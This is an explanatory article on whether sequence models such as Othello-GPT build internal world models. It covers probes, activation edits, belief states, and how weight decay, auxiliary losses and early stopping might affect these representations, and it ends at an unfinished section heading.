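# Whether sequence models keep internal world models under regularisation and early stopping

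## Sequence models, world models and what can change them in training

A sequence model is a neural network trained to predict the next item of a sequence from the items before it. In the large language models behind chatbots, the items, or tokens, are words and pieces of words, but they can also be moves in a board game or turns in a taxi ride. Some of these networks learn which tokens tend to follow which and also represent, in their internal numbers, the situation behind the sequence, such as where the discs lie on the board or which street corner the taxi has reached. Researchers call this representation a world model.

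The training objective has no term for a board or a map, so a world model is a by-product of training. People who train networks routinely penalise large weights, sometimes add a second objective, and always have to decide when to stop. Each of these choices might help a world model form or remove it, even if the choice looks unrelated.

### Predicting the next token

At every position in a sequence the model outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary. Training scores the probability that went to the token which actually came next. The standard score is the cross-entropy loss, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, write for a stretch of T tokens as an average of negative logarithms:

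$$L_{\text{pred}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log p(w_{t+1}\mid w_1,\dots,w_t)$$

Here w_t is the token at position t. A probability of 0.5 on the right token gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The loss is zero only when the probability is 1. For each batch of data, gradient descent moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Nobody has to label the data, because the next token is the label.

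The weights are the numbers that training sets, and once training ends they stay the same for every input. The activations are the numbers the network computes inside its layers for one input. A world model involves both. The position in a particular game can appear only in the activations, while the weights, which training choices change, hold the procedure for working out positions from moves.

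Most current language models are transformers. In a transformer, each token starts as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes through a stack of layers. In every layer, an attention step fetches information from earlier positions, then a small feed-forward network works on each position separately, and both add their output to the existing vector. A final step turns the last vector into probabilities for the next token. A recurrent network, such as the older LSTM, reads one token at a time and carries a state vector forward, so the new state depends on the old state and the new token: $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, w_t)$. A person follows a game in a similar way, updating the board after each turn. A transformer has no such loop. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) point out in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that it would need as many layers as there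 are moves to replay a game step by step. Their games run to 60 moves, and their network has eight layers.

The latent state of a sequence is the true condition of the world behind it, which the model cannot observe directly because it receives only the tokens. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) report in *MetaOthello* that recent work has settled on a working definition of a world model as an internal representation sufficient to reconstruct the latent state. In reinforcement learning, the term means a simulator that an agent runs forward to try out plans, but a world model in the sense used here need not be one. When the past leaves the state uncertain, a model can hold at most a belief state, a summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the full past does. Board games mostly avoid this complication because the moves determine the board.

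### Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A legal move places a disc on an empty square so that a line of enemy discs lies between it and another disc of the mover's colour, and those enemy discs then flip. A square can change colour many times in a game, so judging whether a move is legal requires knowing the current colours, which a list of moves does not show.

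Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each playable square, and the tokens contained no information about which squares are neighbours. One version was trained on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves, and another on most of a collection of about 140,000 championship games between human players. The model's most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the synthetic version and 5.17% for the championship version, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

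Memorised games could in principle explain the low error rate. To test this, Li and colleagues built a training set of the same size with no games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. A model trained on it erred only 0.02% of the time on a test that included these unseen openings. This result rules out memorised transcripts as the explanation. It is slightly weaker evidence against memorised positions because, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, different orders of moves can lead to the same board.

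Representing the board might help a network lower its loss. When the next move is chosen at random from k legal ones, the best possible prediction spreads the probability evenly over those k moves, which gives a loss of log k. A network can achieve this by working out the colours on the board, but any other computation with the same output would have the same loss. Predicting legal moves therefore does not show whether a network represents the board, so one has to examine its internal workings.

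Li and colleagues looked for the board state using probes, small classifiers that take the activations at one layer and predict whether a given square is black, white or empty. A nonlinear probe, itself a tiny neural network, misclassified 1.7% of squares at the best layer of the synthetic model, compared with 9.4% for the championship model and 25.4% for a network with random weights. A linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of the activations, misclassified 20.4% on the synthetic model, not much better than its 26.7% on random weights. The board seemed to be encoded nonlinearly, though the nonlinear probe may have been computing part of the board state itself.

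Better evidence came from editing the activations. Li and colleagues adjusted them until the probe's output changed for one square, then let the network finish its computation. If the network used its internal board, its top predictions should now match the legal moves on the altered board. Counting both false positives and false negatives, they found an average of 0.12 errors per position after the edit and 2.68 without it. The edit worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach (0.06 against 2.59).

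Linear probes had done poorly because of how the squares were labelled. Othello-GPT predicts a move for Black at one step and usually for White at the next, and whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the side about to move. When Nanda and colleagues relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy, up from about 75% with black and white. Editing also became simpler. They added a single direction to the activations at each layer, and the average error was 0.10. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found the same thing in their own eight-layer network, where accuracy reached 99.5%.

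Some of that accuracy may come from the move list alone. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how well a classifier can predict the state of a square from a summary of the moves that ignores flips and records only whether anyone has played on the square, who did, and how long ago. The classifier gets about 80% of squares right. On the original Othello-GPT, Garg's linear probe for mine and yours scored 99%, so the network has computed nearly all of the information that flips add. The linear probe for black and white scored 74%, below the no-flip classifier, so its score is not evidence of a world model.

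The result extends beyond one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5. When trained on the full synthetic data, each model chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. When trained on only 20,000 synthetic games, the models did so 24% to 42% of the time.

Those models were designed for language, but here they learned Othello. It is harder to establish whether a model trained on ordinary text holds a comparable map of the world. Garg checked published probes on Llama-2, a language model from Meta, and found mixed results. For places around the world, linear probes on the largest version accounted for 91% of the variation in location, while the spelling of the names alone accounted for 61%. For places within New York City, the figures were 36% and 33%, too close to tell apart.

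Even Othello-GPT is less accurate than its headline figure, which counts only the most probable move. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) measured the probability that the model would play an illegal move if it sampled its moves from its predictions. This probability rises as the game goes on and reaches 7.1% at move 58.

### Weight decay, auxiliary losses and early stopping

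Many settings of the weights fit the same training data about equally well. One might compute the state of the board, and another might combine shortcuts that happen to give the right moves. A regulariser is anything added to training that favours some of these solutions over others, usually in the hope that the favoured ones do better on new data.

Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each step. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, built it into Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, and named the result AdamW. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the update in the form now common:

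$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} - \eta\lambda\theta_t$$

The symbol θ stands for the weights, η for the learning rate, m̂ for a running average of recent gradients, v̂ for a running average of their squares, and ε for a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The middle term fits the data, and the last term pulls each weight towards zero in proportion to its size, with strength λ. The *Guide* gives 0.1 as the typical λ for large language models. At a learning rate of 0.0003, for example, this shrinks a weight by 0.003% per step, so a weight that receives no gradient would lose half its size in about 23,000 steps.

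With plain gradient descent, weight decay has the same effect as an L2 penalty, an extra term in the loss proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Loshchilov and Hutter proved that this equivalence fails for Adam. Adam divides the whole gradient, including the penalty's part, by √v̂, a running estimate of the gradient's size. Weights with large gradients therefore shrink less than they would under weight decay. AdamW avoids this by subtracting the decay separately. In experiments on image classifiers, they also found that the best decay strength, λ, gets smaller as the number of updates grows.

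Dropout, a different kind of regulariser, switches off each unit of the network with a fixed probability at each training step and leaves all units on after training. A computation that depends on one unit therefore fails part of the time, which favours solutions that spread information across units. According to lecture notes from Duke University, dropout is an attempt to imitate an ensemble of networks with a single network; its theoretical basis is dubious, but it works well in many situations.

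An auxiliary loss is a second objective added to next-token prediction:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda L_{\text{aux}}$$

This λ sets the weight of the second objective and is unrelated to the rate of decay. For Othello, the second objective might be to identify the state of every square, or to predict the network's own activations a few moves ahead. Both losses act on the same layers, so the second can directly shape activations that next-token prediction shapes only indirectly. If λ is large, the second loss can also change them in ways that make prediction worse.

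Early stopping ends training before the loss has converged. In its textbook form the trainer sets aside some validation data, measures the loss on it at intervals, and goes back to the saved weights that did best:

$$t^{*} = \arg\min_{t} L_{\text{val}}(\theta_t), \qquad \text{keep } \theta_{t^{*}}$$

Trainers can't tell right away whether the validation loss has passed its minimum, so they usually stop after a set number of checks without improvement, called the "patience". Nanda and colleagues trained their probes this way, with a patience of 10. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) likens the effect of early stopping to that of an L2 penalty, because the weights can't move as far in fewer steps. Training also stops early when the compute runs out. The validation loss may still be falling at that point, in which case the network misses whatever it would have learned next.

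### What it means to keep a world model

The question of whether a network keeps its world model under any of these choices has three parts, which can have different answers: whether the structure forms at all, whether it lasts as training continues, and whether the model still uses it.

A world model can fail to form simply because there is too little data, as the models trained on 20,000 games suggest. Early stopping bears most directly on formation, since a network stopped too soon may never develop a representation of the board. The Othello experiments above cannot show whether such a representation lasts, because they probed only finished networks. Finding out requires running the same test on checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at successive points in training. Tracking the loss is not enough, because it measures only predictions, and a network could in principle keep improving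 them while replacing one internal method with another.

Of the three, use is the easiest to take for granted. Hazineh and colleagues trained smaller versions of Othello-GPT, down to a single layer with a single attention head. That network predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe read the board from its activations about as accurately as from the first layer of the eight-layer network (91%). But when they edited the board encoded in the activations of one-layer networks, the predictions did not change to match. A four-layer network did use its encoded board. In the eight-layer network, edits worked in the middle layers but had no effect in the last two, where the probe's accuracy was still close to its highest.

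Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 onwards, the correct set of legal moves could sometimes be read from an earlier layer than the complete board. They suspect that simpler circuits take over late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal anyway. Yet editing the network's internal board still changed its predictions in these endgames, with an average error of 0.112, so the network appears to use both the board and the simpler circuits. A training choice could change how much it relies on each without changing a probe's score.

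## What it means for a sequence model to have a world model

The term "world model" still has no agreed meaning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists learned simulators, video generators and models of how an environment changes among its current uses. For a sequence model, the term can mean any of four claims: that a probe can decode the state of the world from the activations, that the network uses this state, that it updates the state correctly, or that it contains a simulator it can run forward. One of these claims can be true of a network when another is false. For example, a probe could decode the board from the one-layer Othello networks, but edits to that board did not change the networks' moves as they should have.

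### States, transitions and simulators

Three of the researchers behind Othello-GPT have since made the claim about decoding exact. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, start from a world W and an observation function α, which turns the world into the data X that the network receives. They then cut the network in two at some layer. The part before the cut, f₁, turns the data into activations Z, and the part after it, f₂, turns the activations into outputs Y. The activations contain a world model M if a function φ maps the world to M, a function g maps the activations to M, and both routes give the same answer:

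$$\varphi(w) = g\big(f_1(\alpha(w))\big) \quad \text{for every } w \in W$$

Applied to Othello-GPT, the symbols mean the following.

| Symbol | Meaning | In Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| W | the world | the game |
| α, X | observation function and data | writing down the moves, and the resulting list |
| f₁, Z | first part of the network and its activations | the layers up to the probe |
| f₂, Y | rest of the network and its outputs | the later layers and the next-move probabilities |
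| φ, M | modelling function and world model | marking each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" |
| g | readout | the linear probe |

Both φ and g must come from a class of simple functions chosen in advance, usually linear functions for g. Without that limit, any network that only preserved the move list would count as having a world model, because a complicated enough g could replay the game from the moves. Real networks satisfy the equation only approximately.

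Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add conditions that rule out trivial cases. A world model counts as "learned" only if no equally simple function can recover it from the raw input. Othello-GPT does well on this test, since a summary of the moves that ignores flips gets only about 80% of squares right. Maps of the world in language models are harder to judge, because simple statistics of which words occur together already contain a rough map.

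A world model is "emergent" only if no simple function can read it off the output either. Otherwise the task forces the network to represent it, and finding it inside the network is unsurprising. For example, if a network were also trained to name the colour of every square, its representation of the board would no longer be emergent by this standard, however accurate it was.

Neither condition ensures that the network uses M. For that, some aspect of the output, such as which moves the network treats as legal, has to follow from M. If h picks out that aspect and φ₂ computes it from M, the requirement is

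$$h\big(f_2(z)\big) = \varphi_2\big(g(z)\big)$$

On ordinary inputs this can hold by coincidence, if M happens to correlate with what the network uses. It is much more telling when it holds for activations created by a causal intervention, which no real input produces. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model that meets this requirement "causal".

Accuracy alone does not show that a system has a world model. They give the example of a program that looks up tic-tac-toe positions in a table of move sequences. It is always right, but it would be odd to say it has a model of the game. They also expect a general-purpose system to have at most "local" world models, which work for only some kinds of input.

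This definition covers states but not the transitions between them. *MetaOthello* defines a game by a starting board, a validation rule that gives the legal moves on any board, and an update rule that gives the next board after any move. One of its variants, NoMidFlip, has the same starting board and validation rule as Othello, but a move flips only the two outermost discs of a captured line. The same list of moves can therefore produce different boards in the two games. A probe that reads the current board correctly is indirect evidence that the network has the right update rule, and only for the positions tested.

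In reinforcement learning, a world model is a simulator of an agent's environment. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained a large network to model the environment and then a small controller to perform a task with its help. The designers of such a system decide which part is the model, so nobody has to search for it. The system may still not contain a world model in the sense defined above. As Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out, a network can predict what happens next in an environment without holding the state in a form that a simple function can read.

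### Belief states

Belief states, which stand in for exact states when the past leaves the world uncertain, have a precise definition too. Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *The Belief State Transformer*, call a vector a belief state for the tokens so far if some function of that vector alone can sample the rest of the sequence from the correct distribution. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, write the same idea as an equation. A summary b_t of the first t tokens is a belief state if

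$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X_{t+1:T}) \mid b_t\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X_{t+1:T}) \mid X_{1:t}\big]$$

for every bounded function f of the future tokens. The word "every" matters a great deal. The probability of the next token is one such function, and so is the probability that a particular word turns up forty tokens later. A summary that gets only the next token right is not a belief state.

The full list of past tokens trivially satisfies the definition, so the interesting claim is that a network compresses the relevant information from those tokens into a single fixed-size vector.

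When the hidden states of the world are known, the natural belief state is a probability for each of them. Suppose a source has two hidden states, A and B. In state A it emits the symbol "a" with probability 0.8 and "b" otherwise, and in state B the reverse. After each symbol it switches state with probability 0.1. An observer who knows these rules, but has seen nothing yet, gives A a probability of 0.5. Seeing an "a" raises this by Bayes' rule:

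$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8$$

The source may now switch, so the probability that it is in A for the next symbol drops a little:

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

If the next symbol is again "a", the belief rises further:

$$\frac{0.74 \times 0.8}{0.74 \times 0.8 + 0.26 \times 0.2} \approx 0.92$$

If the second symbol had been "b", the belief in A would have fallen below 0.5, to about 0.42, because the more recent symbol has more weight. Counting the symbols is therefore not enough to compute the belief, because "ab" and "ba" contain the same symbols but lead to beliefs of about 0.42 and 0.58.

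For any number of hidden states, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write the update as

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

η is the row of probabilities for the hidden states, **1** is a column of ones, and each entry of the matrix T^(x) is the probability of emitting x and moving from one given state to another. The formula combines both steps of the example, so the first "a" raises the belief in A from 0.5 to 0.74 in one update.

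### Beliefs in trained networks

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sources of this kind and looked for the beliefs in the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. One source, called Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. A belief about its hidden state consists of three probabilities that sum to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where the possible beliefs form a fractal. A linear regression from the 64 numbers in the network's last layer reproduced this fractal, which took shape gradually during training. The regression also worked on held-out inputs when they fitted it on only 20% of the inputs. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle, so the fractal did not come from the fitting.

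In Mess3, though, as in the two-state example, different beliefs give different next-token probabilities, so a network that represented only its next prediction might look much the same as one that represented beliefs. A second source, RRXOR, makes it possible to distinguish them. It repeatedly emits two random bits followed by a third that is 1 only if they differ. An observer can be in 36 different belief states, many of which give identical predictions for the next bit. The distances between the network's internal representations closely matched the distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) but poorly matched those between next-bit predictions (R² = 0.31). Shai and colleagues could recover these beliefs only by combining the activations of all layers.

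This is good evidence that networks can represent more than they need to predict the next token. However, the sources had three to five hidden states, and Shai and colleagues did not test whether the networks use these beliefs to compute their predictions.

Poker is a more realistic test, because each player's cards are hidden from the others. Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, trained a GPT-2-style model on more than two million simulated six-player hands and stopped when the validation loss no longer improved. They write the ideal prediction as an average over the hidden situations z, weighted by how likely each is given the history h_t:

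$$p(x_{t+1} \mid h_t) = \sum_z p(x_{t+1} \mid z, h_t)\, p(z \mid h_t)$$

The last factor is the belief state. A nonlinear probe identified the rank of a player's hand (a pair, three of a kind and so on) about 98% of the time, and a linear probe about 80%. But the rank follows from that player's own cards and the cards on the table, so it involves no uncertainty. Equity, a hand's chance of winning when the opponents' cards are unknown, is a better test. The nonlinear probe's estimates of equity had a correlation of 0.59 with simulated values, so they explain about a third of the variation. Equity is also a single number, whereas a full belief would cover more than a thousand possible pairs of cards for each opponent. These results suggest that the model holds a partial belief, but Kamel and colleagues report no edits to the activations, so the study does not establish whether the model uses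 it.

*MetaOthello* gives better evidence that a network uses what it represents. One of its networks was trained on a mixture of unlabelled Othello and NoMidFlip games. Early in a game, the moves are often legal under both sets of rules, so the best prediction weights each game's legal moves by the probability of that game. From the fifth of eight layers onwards, a linear probe could read this probability to within about 0.1. Steering the small circuit that carries it changed the network's predictions. Among moves legal in exactly one of the two games, the share of probability on Othello's moves was 0.48 before the edit, 0.68 after steering towards Othello and 0.01 after steering towards NoMidFlip.

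Another network in the same study shows that a network may keep little information about a board state once that information stops helping it predict moves. It was trained on a mix of Othello and DelFlank, a variant in which captured discs are removed. Past move 12, a random DelFlank game is almost never still legal in Othello. On the rare sequences that remain legal in both, a probe read the Othello board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only 67%, although both are equally well defined.

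### Does good prediction require a world model?

People often argue that a network which predicts well must have a world model. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The tokens come from a world with hidden states, and the past bears on the future only through what it reveals about them.
2. Training brings the network close to the best possible predictions.
3. The best possible predictions require the network to keep apart any two pasts that lead to different futures.
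4. A network that keeps them apart does so by representing the state of the world, and it computes its predictions from that representation.

The premise about hidden states holds by construction for games. It can also be made true for ordinary text, but it then loses most of its content. Shai and colleagues note that a machine with hidden states could have produced any collection of token sequences, if it is allowed infinitely many states. The belief state would then have far more dimensions than the network's vectors, so the network could hold at best a compressed version of it. It is unknown which parts of the belief state would survive the compression.

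Near-perfect prediction is much weaker evidence of a world model than perfect prediction. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that in a world with finitely many states and fixed rules, a model that allows exactly the valid next tokens after every valid sequence also allows exactly the valid sequences, however long. Nearly exact prediction doesn't guarantee this. In the paper's example, players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and any column with space left is a legal move. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 has no information about the board, yet when the columns are 1,000 discs deep, its predictions are valid in more than 99% of states.

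No network in the Othello experiments makes the best possible predictions, and stopping training early leaves a network further from them. The argument is therefore weakest for the networks stopped earliest.

The problem with the premise about keeping pasts apart is that two pasts can call for the same next prediction but different later ones. Suppose that a taxi can go north or east at both corner P and corner Q, and that drivers choose each direction equally often. The right prediction at either corner is half north and half east, so a model predicts just as well there if it treats P and Q as one place. The difference appears at the next turn, one block north, where a taxi coming from P can turn west and one coming from Q cannot.

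Shai and colleagues use this delay to argue for belief states. Any difference between two futures eventually becomes a difference in some next token, and a network that has discarded the distinction by then will get that token wrong. The reasoning is sound for a recurrent network, because its state vector is all it keeps of the past. If P and Q lead to the same vector, the network cannot tell them apart later.

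A transformer still has access to the earlier turns. It can use the same vector for P and Q when predicting the next turn. Once the taxi has moved north, the model can use the whole list of turns to determine that the taxi came from P. It therefore passes every next-token test, including the later one, even though its final vector at the corner does not distinguish the two places. Teoh and colleagues argue that transformers are under no inherent pressure to compress the past because their memory grows with the sequence and attention can look up any part of it when needed.

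Hu and colleagues prove that, for some sources, a transformer can predict every next token perfectly even though the vector that enters its output step is not a belief state. For example, suppose a source produces either "0 c 0" or "1 c 1". After the first symbol, the next one is certain to be "c", so the final vector at that position doesn't need to record whether the first symbol was 0 or 1. At the next position, attention fetches the first symbol from a lower layer. In a standard transformer, later positions never read the final layer's output, which also makes it less surprising that the RRXOR beliefs were missing from that layer. Teoh and colleagues prove that the final vector is guaranteed to be a belief state if training also makes the network predict its own next latent state perfectly.

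A sequence model can't always postpone working out the current state. An Othello network needs the current colours to predict the next move, so it has to work out much of the board at every turn. The loss rewards the network for representing distinctions that affect the next token, but not for holding a distinction that matters only later and that attention can recover by then. If a regulariser removes structure without harming the predictions, we would expect it to remove these later distinctions first.

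The remaining premise is that a network represents what it distinguishes as a state. The tic-tac-toe table already shows that this need not be true. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts RRXOR perfectly, even though its activations do not contain the beliefs in linear form. Prediction therefore does not require linear beliefs, although gradient descent tends to find them.

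In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. They found a different, meaningless law for each of five samples of solar systems, while a model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law. This shows that the network did not organise new learning around the Newtonian state, though a probe might still have found that state in its activations.

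Their Othello results suggest merging like that in the street example. When they trained networks further to output the whole board, the predicted board was often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the true one. This is compatible with the near-perfect probe scores on Othello-GPT, because those scores measure accuracy on each square separately. At 99.5% accuracy per square, about a quarter of all boards would contain a mistake if the errors were independent.

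### What capable agents must encode

A stronger result is available for agents that pursue goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent in an environment with finitely many states, all of which it can observe and reach from one another. The agent's policy takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. Goals can consist of up to n sub-goals in sequence, or of a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. The policy alone then determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

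$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof offers the agent a choice between two goals. Both require it to try the same action in the same state many times, but one requires a certain result to occur at most k times and the other requires it to occur more than k times. The agent's first action shows which goal it has chosen, and the value of k at which it switches goals shows how probable the result is.

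For a transition that happens half the time, an agent with n = 50 and δ = 0.1 has an error of at most 0.11. If undertraining leaves the agent able to handle only five sub-goals, the limit rises to 0.37, which is too loose to give much information about the probability. An agent with δ = 0.9 would need goals 442 steps deep to get back to a limit of 0.11. The limit is loosest, relative to the probability, for rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, the first agent's limit is 0.02, twice the probability itself, so its world model may omit the transition entirely.

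These figures are only upper bounds on the error. A badly trained agent could have a more accurate world model than its actions reveal, for instance because it plans poorly. In experiments with a random 20-state environment, Richens and colleagues found that agents trained on more data could handle longer goals, and that the models recovered from them became more accurate at about the rate the theorem suggests. This held even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption.

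The theorem does not cover a model that only predicts the next token, because such a model receives no goals and chooses no actions. Training also scores it one token at a time, which makes it comparable to an agent that must reach its goals immediately after its first action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be perfect at these goals without encoding any transition probabilities. The comparison is loose, since a next-token predictor does output probabilities. If the tokens were the states of the world, a perfect predictor would be a model of the transitions. In most sequences of interest, however, the tokens are only evidence of the state.

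Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the whole state, provided δ is below one half. But the goals must still refer to the true hidden states. Cifuentes notes that if they refer only to what the agent observes, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. Next-token prediction also refers only to what the model observes.

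## How world models are tested: probes, edits to activations and behaviour

Researchers test for a world model either by reading and editing a network's activations or by checking whether its predictions fit a single underlying world. The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about the same network, as they have for a transformer trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. Judging whether weight decay or early stopping removed a world model therefore requires knowing what each test measures.

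### Training and scoring a linear probe

Othello-GPT shows the usual procedure. The researcher freezes the network, runs it on many games and records the activations after one layer at every move. A program that follows the rules of Othello supplies the true board for each of these vectors. For each square, the probe is a matrix W that turns the vector x, which has 512 numbers, into three probabilities:

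$$p(\text{mine},\ \text{yours},\ \text{empty} \mid x) = \text{softmax}(Wx)$$

The softmax function turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that sum to one. Gradient descent then adjusts only W to raise the probability of the correct label. With 64 squares, the probe has 64 × 3 × 512, or about 98,000, adjustable numbers.

Nanda and colleagues had 3.5 million games to train their probes, although the probes converged after about 100,000 samples. They trained a separate probe for each layer and scored it on 1,000 new games by the share of squares it labelled correctly. Accuracy rose from 90.9% at the earliest layer to 99.6% at the second-to-last. The baseline, always guessing the most common colour for a square at that point in the game, scores 61.8%.

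A high probe score shows that the activations contain the information in a form the probe can extract. It doesn't show that the network worked the information out. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that the probe may have learned to do that itself. A high score also doesn't show whether later layers use the information. Low scores are hard to interpret too, because a probe trained on the wrong labels can miss a representation, as happened with the labels "black" and "white" in Othello-GPT.

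### Controls for probes

A simple control is to train the same probe on a network with the same architecture and random weights. An untrained network transforms its input but retains information about it, so this baseline can be surprisingly high. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) predicted the latitude and longitude of Manhattan intersections from the activations of a taxi model. The probe accounted for 98.8% of the variation in both when applied to the trained network. With a random network, it accounted for 53% of the variation in latitude and 47% in longitude, so only the difference can be attributed to training.

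The control can also be too weak. Nanda and colleagues' probe on a random network labelled only 34% to 37% of squares correctly, whereas guessing the most common colour would have got 61.8% right. That probe had not even learned the base rates, so the gap in accuracy between it and the probe on Othello-GPT overstates the effect of training Othello-GPT.

Hewitt and Liang proposed a different check, the control task, which keeps the network and replaces the labels. Their original task was to read the part of speech of each word, out of 45 possible tags, from the activations of ELMo, an older recurrent language model. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared. Nothing about English grammar helps with this task, so a probe can do well on it only by memorising words. They call the difference between the two accuracies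 selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on control labels}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The network was 0.1 points more accurate on the real tags, but its score is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang made such probes more selective by shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units or by applying the right amount of weight decay to the probe. Dropout, then the most popular way of restraining a probe, did not reliably help, and neither did stopping the probe's training early.

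Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because that layer makes the word easier to identify. Comparing two training settings risks the same error, because a setting that only makes the input tokens easier to read could appear to improve the world model.

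Games and routes need control labels that account for position in the sequence, because position is the main shortcut a probe can exploit there. Late in an Othello game, for example, most squares are full whatever the moves were. *Refit the Probe* (2026) gives each sequence the full series of labels from another sequence. On a task that requires tracking permutations of three objects, control probes scored between 17.5% and 17.9%, as position alone predicts, while every real probe scored at least 93.8%. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles labels only among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, so they were using more than a state's position in the sequence.

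Control tasks assume that random labels cannot be read from the representation, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption, because a probe that looked highly selective by other measures scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech tags. If a word's identity is easy to read from the activations, any labelling based on words is easy to read too, so a high control score may reflect the activations rather than memorisation by the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure accounts for how hard the labels are to extract, so it needs less tuning of the probe.

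A linear probe can only compute weighted sums of activations, so it doesn't suit every case. Running a nonlinear probe on the same activations shows whether that restriction mattered.

### Editing the activations

To find out whether a network uses what a probe reads, researchers change it and watch the predictions. In Othello-GPT, the simplest edit adds a multiple of the probe's own direction d, for example the one for "mine" at square C4, to the activations at each layer:

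$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

The researcher chooses the strength α. The rest of the computation then runs as normal, and the researcher compares the network's N most probable moves with the N moves that are legal on the altered board.

Nanda and colleagues used this method to erase discs as well as to change their colour. Adding the "empty" direction left an average of 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 without the edit. They had also found a direction that marks the discs flipped by the latest move. Subtracting it for one disc had a weaker effect, cutting the errors from 1.69 to 0.49. That direction clearly affects the network's predictions, but it is not the only thing that determines them.

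An edit is good evidence when it produces a specific change that the researcher predicted. Large enough changes to the activations disturb any network, so a fair test includes edits of the same size in random directions. An edit can also work even though the network normally gets its answer another way. Removing a direction instead of adding one may not solve this problem, because the same information may also lie in other directions. *Refit the Probe* argues in its subtitle that removing a single direction is not a test of necessity. Fitting a new probe after the removal shows whether the information is gone.

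Some probe results still lack a causal test. Cao and colleagues trained linear probes that separate legal from illegal moves in Othello-GPT and identify which rule a move breaks. They also found that illegal moves change how far the activations shift from one move to the next. Using this difference, a detector with no labels ranks a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time. They have not yet edited the activations towards a violation, so it is unknown whether the network's predictions depend on these signals.

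### Is the board only a bag of heuristics?

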